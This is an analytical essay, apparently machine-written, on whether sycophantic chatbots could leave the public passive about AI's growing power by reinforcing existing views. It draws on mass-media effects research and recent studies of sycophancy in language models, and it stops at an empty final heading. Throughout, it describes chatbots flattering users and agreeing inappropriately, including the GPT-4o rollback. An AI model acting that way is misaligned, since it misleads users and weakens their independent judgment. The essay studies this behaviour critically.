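# Reinforcement of existing views as a route to public acquiescence to AI

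## The claim and the terms it depends on

In the study of mass media, reinforcement occurs when a message maintains or strengthens the views people already hold. Researchers who followed American voters through the election campaigns of the 1940s found it far more common than conversion. The finding that mass media seldom convert anyone is called minimal effects. Conversational AI systems make reinforcement relevant again because they tend to agree with their users. The question is whether they could leave the public passive about the growing power of AI without changing anyone's mind.

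A hypothetical payroll clerk believes that AI companies know what they are doing and that somebody in government must be keeping an eye on them. In January she says so to a chatbot, which tells her that this is a sensible view. The subject comes up again every few weeks, and the chatbot agrees each time. Meanwhile, her employer starts using an AI system to approve overtime, her bank uses one to approve loans, and the county uses one to sort benefit claims. She could object through a staff consultation, a public comment period or an election, but she doesn't. A pollster asks for her view of AI in January and again in December, and she gives the same answer both times. The usual measure of persuasion, which compares opinions before and after, would show no change.

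The chatbot may have made no difference, and she might have been just as content and quiet without it. Or, without it, a colleague's bad experience with the overtime system, an article, or a doubt that nobody smoothed over might have made her less content or less quiet. Much of the difficulty of the subject is that the pollster gets the same answers from her whether or not the chatbot made a difference.

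### Reinforcement, activation and conversion

The clerk's prior view is whatever she thought or leaned towards before the conversations. Reinforcement is an influence that keeps a person in a view, or strengthens it, compared with what would have happened without that influence. People often leave out the comparison. Klapper's *What We Know About the Effects of Mass Communication* (1957) refers to "reinforcement, or constancy of opinion" as if the two were the same, but an opinion can stay constant without being reinforced. Suppose a scale runs from −3 (AI is in terrible hands) to +3 (excellent hands), and the clerk is at +2 in both January and December, so her change over the year is zero. If she would have slid to +1 without the chatbot, its effect is a full point, which the before-and-after figures do not show. If she would have stayed at +2 anyway, the chatbot had no effect on her position.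 Researchers cannot observe the same person in December both with and without the chatbot, so they have to estimate the missing result from comparable people who did not use it, ideally people assigned at random.

A view can also get stronger in extremity, which is how far it lies from the midpoint of the scale, or in certainty, which is how sure its holder is of it. Surveys often don't distinguish the two. The clerk could stay at +2 all year while going from fairly sure to too sure to be argued out of it.

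Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, worked out how that could happen to a whole population while its average belief did not change. The user in their model updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. She settles on a hypothesis, tells the chatbot, and gets back an example. A sycophantic chatbot draws the example from the world as it would be if her hypothesis were true, whereas an unbiased one would draw it from the world as it is. She doesn't know the chatbot is sycophantic, so she counts the example as fresh evidence.

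Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and everyone starts out giving A a 60 per cent chance. In the model, people state each answer with the probability they assign to it, so six in ten say A and four in ten say B. The chatbot then gives each person examples that support the answer they stated, and with enough examples each becomes nearly certain of it. Six in ten still say A, and the average belief in A is still 60 per cent, but almost no one is in doubt. The result depends on users taking the examples at face value. Someone who knew that the chatbot was fitting its evidence to her guess would have no reason to become more certain.

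Activation means bringing an undecided person to the position that their background and leanings already favoured. Lowery and De Fleur, in *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*, describe how it works on voters: a campaign arouses their interest, they pay more attention, they pick out the messages that suit their leanings, and they decide. The clerk's brother has never thought about AI, but he trusts large firms and dislikes fuss. If he asks a chatbot one idle question and comes away believing that AI is in good hands, that is activation, because he had no opinion about AI to reinforce.

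Conversion means moving a person from one side of a question to the other. On the scale above, this requires a change of sign, so a critic who softens from −3 to −1 has not converted, though an AI company may welcome the change. The division into activation, reinforcement and conversion comes from *The People's Choice*, a study of the 1940 presidential election in one Ohio county. Lazarsfeld's *The Reinforcement Effect* appears there between the chapters on activation and conversion.

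### Acquiescence, complacency and deference

Acquiescence means not resisting a transfer of decisions to AI systems or to those who run them, whatever one privately thinks of it. It requires less than consent does. The clerk can acquiesce to the overtime system by doing nothing, but to consent she would have to consider it and agree to it.

Complacency is the belief that nothing is wrong or that nothing needs doing. It is different from acquiescence, though the clerk shows both. Her neighbour is not complacent, since he thinks the benefits system is a disgrace, but he acquiesces because he supposes that complaining is useless. The clerk might fight the overtime system if it cost her forty dollars, while remaining happy about AI in general. Anyone who argues that complacent opinions lead to an acquiescent public has to show that those opinions keep people from acting.

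Deference is accepting another's judgment in place of one's own. It can look like agreement from outside, but changing the other party's answer reveals the difference. Suppose the chatbot now said that the county's system was wrongly rejecting claims. If the clerk argued, she had held her own view all along, whereas if she simply changed her mind, she had been deferring. Deference therefore doesn't favor any particular view, and a deferential public might well protest if its chatbots urged it to. It does overlap with acquiescence when a person lets a chatbot decide how she votes, because she has given up a decision without resistance.

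### Sycophancy and where it comes from

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter its user beyond what the evidence warrants. A chatbot that confirms a true statement is not being sycophantic. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) count only inappropriate agreement, meaning agreement given where the context called for correction, qualification or resistance. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) use a looser working definition, active affirmation of the user's views, and compare it with an AI that stays neutral and another that pushes back. The difference matters in the clerk's case because whether AI is in good hands is contested. A chatbot that says yes to her meets the second definition, but to show that its agreement was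 inappropriate under the first, one has to name the qualification it left out.

Sycophancy also differs from plain error. Batista and Griffiths distinguish a hallucination, which introduces a falsehood, from a sycophantic answer, which repeats a belief the user already held. They test for sycophancy by asking a chatbot whether it's just you or films are getting longer, then whether it's just you or they are getting shorter. The chatbot will probably agree both times. The same test works on the clerk's question. A system that tells the clerk that AI is in good hands and tells her neighbour that it is in bad ones is sycophantic. If it agrees with her and argues with him, it may instead have a status quo lean, a tendency to favour an arrangement because it already exists.

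Training a chatbot on human approval tends to make it sycophantic. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers adjust the chatbot towards answers that score well. If raters even slightly favour answers that side with the person asking, the reward model can learn that preference and the adjustment can amplify it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that, in the idealised case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how hard the developer optimises, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If a model initially endorses a user's mistake half the time, and every endorsement scores half a point higher than every correction, training raises endorsement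 to 62 per cent with β at 1 and to 88 per cent with β at 4. If corrections score higher, endorsement falls.

Shapira and his co-authors used publicly available reward models to score answers to questions in which the user had signalled a wrong belief. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of these questions, agreeing with the user scored higher than correcting the belief. When they selected the best-scoring answer from larger and larger pools, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others.

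Raters do prefer answers that agree with the user, but the preference is small. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, described 15,000 pairs of answers by 23 features and found that matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But no single feature shifted the probability by more than about 6 per cent, and raters also rewarded truthfulness. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human judgments and found that the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in one collection and 1.5 in another, and it was often widest where agreement was appropriate.

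A small bias toward agreement can still matter once a company optimises for it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, among several other changes. The model became so sycophantic that OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

Most sycophancy may not originate in training for approval. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models at each stage of training. After instruction tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers, every model already had at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy score it would have after the next stage, preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. These results count against the standard explanation but don't refute it,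 because a sizeable part of the sample answers came from larger commercial models that had already gone through preference training.

For someone who talks to one system for a year, what happens after training could matter as much as training itself. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of a synthetic user directly before that user's question, roughly as a chatbot with a memory might. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average, with a range from 0.3 to 21.4. It was far more common when the user gave no sign of being open to disagreement. The clerk has told the chatbot what she thinks many times, so she is close to the kind of user most likely to receive such agreement.

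### The argument

With those terms in hand, the case for worry goes like this:

1. Communication that converts few people can still hold views in place.
2. Views held in place can lead to acquiescence.
3. Agreeable AI strengthens the views people hold.
4. Enough of those views are complacent, or the strengthening tilts towards inaction.
5. As an alternative to premise 4, trust in an agreeable AI turns into deference.

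Conclusion: public acquiescence to AI could come about with no conversion.

The argument needs premise 4 because reinforcement can strengthen any view. An agreeable chatbot that soothes the clerk will also tell her neighbour that he is right to be angry, and if it strengthens everyone's views equally, the visible result might be more protest. The argument therefore requires either that enough people are already content or that something, such as a bias toward the status quo, makes the chatbot better at calming people than at rousing them.

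The deference route in premise 5 doesn't really depend on premise 3, since a person may come to rely on a chatbot without becoming any surer of her opinions. Ibrahim and colleagues saw something like this over three weeks of conversations about personal problems. But someone who begins the year distrusting AI advice and ends it trusting that advice has changed her mind about whether to trust it, so deference supports the conclusion only where it grows out of habit or out of trust that already existed in some form.

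Premises 1 and 2 are partly conceptual. A count of people who changed their minds doesn't measure how many others would have changed theirs if nothing had prevented it, and that part of premise 1 needs no data. The "can" in premise 2 needs none either, because the meaning of acquiescence allows people to leave a transfer of power unresisted without changing their minds. Whether campaigns actually keep people from changing their views, and whether those people then fail to resist, are empirical questions. Premises 3 to 5 are entirely empirical, although someone has to decide which opinions are complacent before counting them.

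### What "sufficient" means

A stronger version of the conclusion is that reinforcement would be sufficient for acquiescence. Klapper seems to rule this out. He wrote that mass communication ordinarily does not serve as a "necessary and sufficient cause" of effects on its audience. It works alongside other influences, such as people's predispositions and the groups they belong to, and contributes to reinforcement without being its sole cause.

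But he was arguing against the idea that a message produces its effect alone, and hardly anything is sufficient in that sense. "Sufficient" here means enough given ordinary background conditions, as striking a match is enough to light it if the match is dry and there is oxygen. For AI, those conditions would include firms and governments that are already moving decisions to AI systems, objections that take time and effort, and no disaster large enough to make people break their routines. If a chatbot's mistake had just emptied a million bank accounts, a year of pleasant agreement would probably not keep the clerk quiet, and the claim does not imply that it would. The claim also does not imply that reinforcement is necessary, since people can acquiesce out of fear, exhaustion or ignorance, or because somebody converted them.

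Reading the word this way risks counting the claim as true even when the background conditions alone would have led to acquiescence. If the clerk would have let everything pass anyway, reinforcement plus the background is still followed by acquiescence, but the chatbot has done nothing. So the claim should count as true only if noticeably more people would have objected under the same conditions with a neutral chatbot or none. In the clerk's case, this means the clerk would then have filled in the consultation form at least now and then.

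## What the minimal-effects studies found about reinforcement

The belief that campaigns strengthen views far more often than they change them rests largely on a study of Erie County, Ohio. In May 1940, the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld sent interviewers to every fourth house in the county, a mix of farms and factories on Lake Erie between Cleveland and Toledo. About 43,000 people lived there, and in every presidential election of the century so far they had voted much as the country did. Lazarsfeld wanted to observe how they chose a candidate that autumn, when the choice would be between Franklin Roosevelt, who was seeking a third term, and Wendell Willkie, a utilities executive who had never held public office.

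### Erie County, 1940

His team picked about 3,000 people who resembled the county's population in traits such as age, sex and schooling, and drew from them four matched groups of 600. The main group gave an interview every month from May to November, seven in all. An ordinary poll interviews each voter once, but this design, known as a panel, could track a voter who became unsure and then made up her mind. Monthly interviews might also change how people thought about the election, so the team used the other three groups as a check. Each gave a single further interview, in July, August or October. According to Lowery and De Fleur, their answers hardly differed from the main panel's.

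Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet published the results in 1944 as *The People's Choice*. About half of the voters had already chosen a candidate in May and never changed their minds. Another 28 per cent settled on a candidate only late in the campaign. About 15 per cent started with a candidate, became undecided and then returned to their first choice, while 8 per cent switched to the other candidate and rarely switched back.

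The three researchers also sorted voters by how the campaign had affected them. More than half were classed as reinforced, about 14 per cent as activated and about 8 per cent as converted. The rest, at most about 28 per cent, included people on whom the campaign had no visible effect.

The team could explain activation better than their other results, because they could guess how most people would vote from how well off they were, whether they were Protestant or Catholic, and whether they lived in the country or in town. The resulting scale ran from the rich Protestant farmer at the Republican end to the Catholic labourer in Sandusky, the county's main town, at the Democratic end. At the Republican end 74 per cent voted Republican, and at the Democratic end 83 per cent voted Democratic. In the two middle categories the guess was right for only 61 and 56 per cent.

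Suppose a well-off Protestant farmer has no candidate in June. The campaign makes him curious, and following it makes him more curious. He reads complaints about the third term and spending in Washington closely, because they fit what he and his neighbours already think, and skims the rest. By October he has a candidate and a set of reasons. Lowery and De Fleur point out that he has given the other side almost no systematic hearing, which puts him some way from the ideal voter of the civics textbook. The campaign has given him a vote intention, but anybody who knew his income, church and address could have predicted his choice in June.

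The vote of a prosperous Catholic or a poor farmer was harder to predict, because his circumstances pulled him toward both parties. Such people put off deciding and were the most likely to switch parties, especially if the election didn't interest them much.

*The People's Choice* describes reinforcement as an effect on people who have already decided. Their own party's material gives them arguments against their doubts and against what the other side says, and it helps them keep to their choice until they vote. Lowery and De Fleur add that partisans could waver or even change sides if their party did nothing to keep them in line, but *The People's Choice* did not test what would have happened without the campaign.

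### Klapper's generalizations

Joseph Klapper, a researcher at Lazarsfeld's Bureau of Applied Social Research at Columbia University, turned results like these into general rules. In his 1957 article he reported that reinforcement was about ten times as common as conversion in Erie County, and nine times as common in a later study of voters in Elmira, New York. The first ratio doesn't fit the percentages above. If 8 per cent converted, 80 per cent would have to be reinforced, and with the 14 per cent who were activated the total would be 102 per cent. He must have counted one of the groups differently.

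The article also sets out five generalizations, which became the frame of his 1960 book, *The Effects of Mass Communication*. In plainer words than his they are:

1. Mass communication usually works through other influences on its audience, not alone.
2. Those influences usually turn it into one of several things that reinforce whatever is already there.
3. When it does help to bring about change, either the usual influences are out of action or they are themselves pushing towards change.
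4. In some leftover cases it acts directly, as when people learn a slogan through sheer repetition.
5. How well it works also depends on the medium, the message and the situation, for instance on whether people have any way of acting on what they hear.

Klapper gave several reasons for the second rule, which is the important one here. People mostly choose messages they expect to like, interpret the others to fit their views, and forget what doesn't suit them. He compared these habits to a protective net. The groups people belong to add to this protection. In an experiment that Klapper found telling but not quite conclusive, people tended to reject messages that went against their group's norms, and those who valued their membership most resisted most. Opinion leaders, the well-informed acquaintances whom others ask about politics, tend to be especially loyal to the group's standards, so he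 guessed that they too favoured keeping existing views, though he noted that nobody had tested this. Finally, commercial broadcasters avoid giving offence because they need huge audiences.

His evidence for the third rule includes the cases of German and North Korean soldiers who ignored American propaganda while their units held together and became receptive once the units fell apart. By the same reasoning, he expected more direct effects on new issues, where people have no opinion yet and so nothing in place to resist persuasion.

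But Klapper's net explains why the other side's messages fail, without showing whether one's own side's messages succeed. A Republican whose wife, minister and business partners are all Republicans would probably shrug off Roosevelt's radio talks whether or not he ever read a Republican newspaper. If so, the newspaper doesn't reinforce his views by the counterfactual standard, however much he enjoys it. Klapper's second rule is that the media help hold existing views in place, but most of his evidence for it is about the net.

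Klapper was less dogmatic about this than his reputation suggests. He ended the 1957 article by warning against "blindly minimizing" the power of mass communication merely because it works alongside other influences. By 1963 he was directing social research for the broadcaster CBS. That year he published *Mass Communication Research*, a presidential address to America's public opinion researchers, in which he complained that the field had spent too long on yes-or-no questions such as whether violent programmes make children delinquent. He wanted researchers to find out what people use a programme for, what follows from that use, and what would take the programme's place if it weren't there.

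One of Klapper's examples shows why that last question matters. Researchers compared Canadian children who had television with children in a similar town without it. The children with television read fewer comics and pulp magazines and went to fewer films, but they did about as much serious reading as the others. Anyone who looked only at the town with television might have seen reading fall and assumed that television was displacing good books. Klapper also urged his colleagues to set up experiments in otherwise natural conditions instead of waiting for effects to appear, so that they could compress decades of observation into a shorter period. Such an experiment could have shown whether campaigns actually keep people from changing their views.

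### What counting the unchanged leaves out

The Erie County team had no group of voters who missed the campaign. Its control groups tested whether repeated interviewing changed people, and they lived through the same campaign as the main panel. More than half of the voters picked a side and stayed there. The team counted them as reinforced, but it could only infer that the campaign had helped to keep them there.

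Some of those people may barely have noticed the campaign. In the last 12 days before the vote, 54 per cent of the respondents heard at least one political talk on the radio, 51 per cent read at least one front-page campaign story, and 26 per cent read a magazine article about the campaign. Earlier, between half and three quarters of them had ignored such material. The people who paid most attention were already interested and decided. The figures would be the same whether the material kept them loyal or loyal people simply like to read about their own side.

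Reinforcement has to be measured against what would have happened without the campaign. If 100 people who favour a party in May could each live through two versions of the autumn, one with the party's campaign and one without it, with everything else the same, some would stay loyal in both and some would leave in both. Others would stay with the campaign but drift away without it, and these are the only people the campaign kept loyal. The campaign might also drive a few people away. Lazarsfeld and his colleague Robert Merton took this danger seriously enough to advise wartime propagandists on how to avoid it.

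Interviews after a real campaign can count the people who stayed, but they can't separate the loyal from the held. If chance decides who gets the campaign, a subtraction gives an estimate:

share staying with the campaign − share staying without it = share held − share driven away.

If 80 in 100 people keep their original position when there is a campaign and 72 in 100 keep it when there isn't, the campaign's net effect is to hold 8 in 100. Under the Erie County method, all 80 would have counted as reinforced. A campaign that held 10 people and drove away 2 others would also have a net effect of 8.

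Researchers also have to specify exactly what the comparison group goes without. If both parties stopped campaigning, a partisan would lose both the reassurance and the attacks, and might stay just as firm. If only his own party stopped, he would still hear the attacks but no reply to them. The difference between the two cases could be large. Similarly, comparing the clerk's situation to life with a neutral chatbot is different from comparing it to life with no chatbot.

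The nearest thing to direct evidence of reinforcement in the Erie County data is the 15 per cent who became undecided and then returned to their first choice. A survey with interviews only in May and November would have recorded no change in these voters. The campaign may have brought them back, but so may a husband or wife, or the leanings that had produced their first choice. The published percentages are consistent with the campaign having held nearly all of its loyal voters or none of them.

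### Gitlin's critique and Katz's reply

In *Media Sociology* (1978), the sociologist Todd Gitlin made the best-known case against treating unchanged opinions as a sign of weak media. His main target was *Personal Influence* (1955), Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld's study of women in Decatur, Illinois. Interviewers asked the women whether they had recently bought a new brand of coffee or soap flakes, changed their hair or clothes, or changed their minds about a public issue, and who or what had influenced them. Gitlin pointed out that Katz and Lazarsfeld counted a woman who hadn't changed her mind as someone nobody had influenced.

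Gitlin thought this left out two kinds of influence. A friend or a broadcast might talk someone back into a view she had begun to abandon, as happened with the waverers of Erie County. The second kind, which mattered more to him, was influence on people who never began to change their minds. He argued that modern life constantly gives people reasons to change, such as new products, new policies and new issues on which they need an opinion, so a view that stays the same needs explaining as much as one that changes. Likewise, it is not obvious why the clerk's opinion of AI should stay the same in a year when software starts deciding her overtime and her loan applications.

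Gitlin showed that the Decatur method could not have detected an effect that held opinions in place. That is a good reason to ask whether there was one, but it doesn't show that there was. Inattention can also keep an opinion constant, and it was common in Erie County.

His second argument is that Klapper's school ranked reinforcement below persuasion even though it is "an indispensable link between attitudes and actions". He meant that the media, by confirming an opinion, may prepare people to act on it or anchor it in a new routine. He added that reinforcement can harden separate attitudes into an ideology, which then shapes how people interpret later events. A clerk whose trust had hardened in this way might see a mistake in her overtime as a teething problem, while someone with less settled views would start to question the system.

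Preparing people to act is different from settling them into a routine, though, and Gitlin had no data on how often either happens. In Erie County, the party's arguments were supposed to push loyal voters to turn out. The worry about acquiescence is that a confirmed opinion makes it easier to carry on as before. Lazarsfeld and Merton had raised a similar worry in a 1948 essay, well before Gitlin.

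Katz replied to Gitlin's article in *Communications Research Since Lazarsfeld*, a 1987 lecture in Lazarsfeld's memory. He called the article a "painstaking diatribe" and made three objections that bear on reinforcement. One was that the critics had mistaken one part of the Bureau's work for the whole. In 1948 Lazarsfeld had drawn up a table of 16 kinds of media study, crossing four sorts of effect, from immediate responses to changes in institutions, with four sorts of cause, from a single broadcast to the technology itself. He wrote then that short studies would never reveal how the media, over a lifetime, make parts of the world prominent for some people and hide them from others. He also conceded that the American media tended to support the status quo. Lazarsfeld, the founder of this supposedly complacent tradition, had therefore said much of what Gitlin said, though he did far less research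 on it than on short campaigns.

Katz also insisted that the findings about campaigns still held. Advertisers and politicians continued to believe that a campaign could change the views of large numbers of people, but the evidence still didn't support them. Gitlin could accept this without giving up his argument, since a campaign that changes nobody's views may still reinforce the views people already hold.

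Katz's other objection is harder to answer. He asked where the feminist movement came from if the media always prop up the existing order. A theory in which everything keeps people as they are can't explain why they sometimes change. Likewise, anyone who thinks agreeable AI keeps the public quiet has to be able to say when it would fail to do so.

Katz mostly accepted Gitlin's argument about reinforcement. He called it Gitlin's strong point that the media's power might lie in slowing change, so that the "mere" reinforcement that had disappointed researchers looking for big effects could be the biggest effect of all. But he added that testing whether change would come faster without the media was "a nice puzzle". It is still a puzzle for the media as a whole, because no comparable country lacks them. Researchers studying a single channel or chatbot can create the comparison themselves, as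 Klapper proposed in 1963.

### How "limited effects" became a doctrine

In part of this quarrel, critics attacked a version of a theory that Lazarsfeld's researchers never held. Pooley (2023), in *The Plasticity of Social Knowledge*, followed the Bureau's work from the late 1930s to the early 1950s and found that its researchers consistently made the same claim. Mass media campaigns tend not to change minds on their own, but people talking face to face do much better, so a campaign that combined the two might succeed. Lazarsfeld offered this as practical advice, first to promoters of educational radio, then to wartime propagandists, then to people working for peace and racial tolerance, and then, as the Cold War set in, to propagandists again.

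Before the Erie County study was finished, a group of researchers assembled by the Rockefeller Foundation drew on its early results from Ohio in a confidential 1940 report. The report, which Pooley quotes, called for research into "the means by which leadership can secure consent". The study was later remembered for showing how little the media can do, but it initially helped people who wanted to increase the media's influence.

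Katz admitted responsibility for some of the later simplification. In his doctoral dissertation, which became the first part of *Personal Influence*, he had presented the Bureau's findings as a surprise to anyone who believed in all-powerful media and a defenceless public. By 1987 he accepted that this belief, though common among philosophers and critics, had never guided the research. But the contrast made a good story and made the results look like a conclusion about the power of the media in general.

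Janowitz, Schramm and colleagues observe in the encyclopedia entry *Communication, Mass* that laboratory experiments and sample surveys also tended to find small effects, partly because researchers used them mostly to study single messages and short periods. This history weakens the textbook claim that the media do not affect opinions, but it does not show that they keep existing opinions in place. Testing that requires studies with a comparison group, and researchers ran two large ones during the 2020 American election.

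### Two experiments with a comparison group

In the first, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid regular viewers of the conservative channel Fox News to watch its rival CNN. The Columbia Journalism Review's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022) describes the experiment. The researchers found roughly 800 registered voters who said they watched about 14 hours of Fox a week and almost no CNN. Of these, 92 per cent called themselves Republicans. For a month, the researchers paid more than 300 of them 15 dollars an hour to watch CNN and regularly quizzed them on what they had seen. This group watched nearly six hours of CNN a week.

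On Klapper's account, these people should have been very hard to persuade, because they were committed partisans with years of practice at ignoring the other side. Yet Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, found that the participants learned things and became more moderate. For example, they were 5 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to believe that people suffer from long Covid, and 11 points less likely to say that the president should worry more about violent protesters than about the virus. When the payments ended, most of them went back to Fox, and the effects largely faded.

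In an interview with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, the researchers explained this by "partisan coverage filtering", in which a network reports or leaves out information according to whether it helps the network's side. A Fox viewer could then sincerely hold a view for years without rejecting the evidence against it, because he hadn't seen that evidence. Peterson and Kagalwala, in *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt*, report a similar pattern in how partisans see the news itself. They matched survey answers with web-browsing records and found that people are hostile to the other party's news outlets but hardly ever visit them. They argue that the hostility rests on inaccurate stereotypes, which survive because people avoid the outlets, and that some exposure can soften it.

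The Fox experiment suggests a holding effect but doesn't quite prove one. The viewers' opinions were less fixed than they looked, shifting when their viewing changed and going back when they returned to their old habits. However, reinforcement by Fox is the difference between watching Fox and not watching it, and this experiment compared regular Fox viewers with viewers who had been paid to watch a lot of CNN. Opinions might have shifted because Fox had less influence or because CNN was persuasive. Truth or Fiction, a fact-checking site, quotes the researchers as saying that they never told the paid group to stop watching Fox, and some viewers recorded its programmes to watch later. A third group, paid to watch sport or cookery in the same hours, would have helped to separate the two explanations. The fading of the effect doesn't settle the matter either, since people may forget what they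 saw on CNN whether or not they watch Fox.

The second experiment came closer to removing the agreeable material itself. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing*, worked with Facebook's parent company, Meta, and 23,377 users who had agreed to take part. Facebook showed a randomly chosen group of them fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Over about three months around the election, such posts made up about 36 per cent of their feeds, against about 54 per cent for the other participants. If those posts had been sustaining people's views, the views should have weakened at least a little. The researchers found no measurable difference on any of the eight measures they had chosen in advance, which included how extreme people's politics were, how they rated the candidates and whether they believed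 false claims.

By the counterfactual definition, the Facebook study is the better test, and it found no weakening of views. It reduced the influence in question, which is almost exactly what the subtraction above requires. The Fox study, which had a positive result, also introduced a persuasive rival source. Anyone who cites it as proof that friendly media sustain existing views ought to cite the Facebook study too.

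The two results can both be right, because the experiments changed what people knew by very different amounts. The Fox viewers had been getting much of their political news from one source, for two hours a day, and then spent most of an hour a day on a channel that covered other facts. The Facebook users lost about a third of the friendly posts from a feed that contained little politics. They still saw plenty of friendly posts, and they still had television, newspapers and relatives as sources. Cutting one source of agreement may do nothing if the others remain.

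The Fox viewers shifted their views within one month, although their habits were as old as the Facebook users'. This weakens another possible explanation for the Facebook result, which is that three months is too short to change a view that took ten years to form.

These findings modestly support the argument's first premise, that communication which converts few people can still hold views in place. The logic was never in doubt, and the Fox experiment is one case where this probably happened. The Facebook experiment shows that even a large amount of agreeable material doesn't automatically have this effect. The effect seems to depend on how much of what a person hears about a subject comes through one channel, and whether that channel leaves out facts that would have made a difference. The clerk's chatbot may or may not meet these conditions. She talks to it about AI only every few weeks,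 which is far less exposure than 14 hours of television, but if she never discusses AI with anyone else, the chatbot may supply most of what she hears about it.

### A forecast that AI will mostly reinforce

Some political scientists, including Brendan Nyhan, who led the Facebook study, expect AI to follow the old pattern. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) predict that AI is more likely to reinforce people's existing patterns of exposure and behaviour than to transform how they understand politics. They expect most people to keep consuming little political news even when AI is everywhere, and lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion to remain difficult to achieve. In experiments, however, chatbots have shifted opinions in a single conversation.

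They conclude from this that fears about AI and persuasion are probably exaggerated. They expect greater political effects from other uses of AI. It makes it easier for groups with few resources to produce material and monitor people, and governments that control its development may build their preferred version of events into the systems.

This is a reasonable answer to the fear of mass conversion. It is a weaker answer to the fear of acquiescence, because it infers that "there is less to worry about" from "AI will mostly reinforce", the step Gitlin objected to in 1978. Much depends on whether "reinforce" in the forecast means only that people's habits will continue, or that they would have weakened without AI. In the second case AI affects public life, and whether that effect is harmless depends on which habits it sustains. The forecast would be correct about someone who pays little attention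 to politics and continues to pay little attention while her employer, her bank and the county hand their decisions to AI systems.

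## How a view that never changes can lead to acquiescence

Even if chatbots do keep people's views about AI from changing, those people might still fight every transfer of decisions to AI systems, since a firm opinion can lead someone to attend a public meeting as easily as to stay home. The argument's second premise holds in practice only if an unchanged view stops someone who would otherwise have objected. Whether it does depends on what the view is and why the person who holds it keeps quiet.

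### Reasons for keeping quiet

The payroll clerk's contentment and her neighbour's belief that complaining is useless both lead to acquiescence, and so do at least three other states of mind.

| State | What the person thinks | What would probably make them object |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | They have considered the change and favour it | Evidence that it works badly |
| Complacency | Nothing is wrong, or nothing needs doing | A problem they can't overlook |
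| Resignation | The change is wrong, but objecting is useless | A sign that objections work |
| Deference | Whatever a trusted adviser thinks | The adviser giving a different answer |
| Isolation | The change is wrong, but hardly anyone else minds | Finding out that others object too |

An official who counted complaints would find none from any of these people. A pollster who asked whether the change was good would learn a little more, because the resigned and the isolated would say no. To tell those two groups apart, the pollster would also have to ask whether they think objecting works and how many other people they think object.

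Someone may approve of the overtime system because he has compared its decisions with those of the supervisor who used to make them, and found the system fairer. If he is right, he has nothing to object to, and his acquiescence does no harm. The clerk has made no such comparison, so if she is also right, it is only by luck.

A chatbot's agreement could prolong any of these states. In the clerk's case, it only has to leave things as they are. Deference depends on how much people trust the chatbot, which is a separate question. It is harder to explain why agreement would lead people who already think something is wrong to do less, since it confirms their reason to act.

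### Concern that leads nowhere

A colleague of the clerk suspects that the overtime system short-changes part-time staff. One evening she talks to a chatbot about it for forty minutes. It explains how such systems can go wrong and calls her concern reasonable, and she goes to bed feeling better. The staff consultation closes on Friday, and she hasn't sent anything in.

In their 1948 essay, *Mass Communication, Popular Taste and Organized Social Action*, Lazarsfeld and Merton described newspaper readers and radio listeners in much the same position. They imagined a citizen who follows the news closely, worries about it and has plenty of ideas about what somebody should do. After dinner, his radio programmes and a second newspaper, it is time for bed. He has done nothing, but he feels that he has taken part because he confuses knowing about a problem with doing something about it. They called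 this the narcotizing dysfunction, in which following public affairs in the media replaces acting on them. They chose the word "dysfunction" because they assumed that a modern society suffers when many of its citizens are politically inert.

Their hypothesis is partly that reading the newspaper takes up time that could be spent at a meeting, and partly that a well-informed person can feel he has already done his duty. Time hardly matters in the colleague's case, because the consultation form takes ten minutes. If the chatbot kept her from filling it in, it did so by making her feel that she had dealt with the matter. It might be better at this than a newspaper, because she put her complaint into words and got a reply, much as she would have if she had complained to her employer.

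Lazarsfeld and Merton were sure that the effect occurred, but they offered no measurements and admitted that nobody knew how common it was. Later research gives them little support. In *A Virtuous Circle* (2000), the political scientist Pippa Norris drew on surveys from Europe and the United States and found that people who follow the news more also know more about politics and take part in it more. That could be because politically active people like news, and Norris thought that the influence ran both ways.

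Newspaper openings and closings offer a better test, because a reader's interest in politics doesn't determine when a local paper opens. Matthew Gentzkow, Jesse Shapiro and Michael Sinkinson studied well over a century of these events in American counties and reported in 2011 that one more newspaper raised turnout in presidential elections by about 0.3 percentage points. The effect is small, but turnout should have fallen if newspapers made readers politically passive.

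However, these results are about news and voting, and most adults know how and when to vote. Thousands of people also read the same newspaper story at once, and each can assume that others have seen it. The colleague's conversation reached nobody else at her firm. On the other hand, the chatbot could have offered to draft her reply to the consultation, and she might have sent it within a couple of minutes. The research on news is evidence against presuming that informing people makes them passive. But it can't show whether a sympathetic conversation uses up someone's concern or turns it into action, which may depend on a detail such as how the conversation ends.

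### What a contented person doesn't hear

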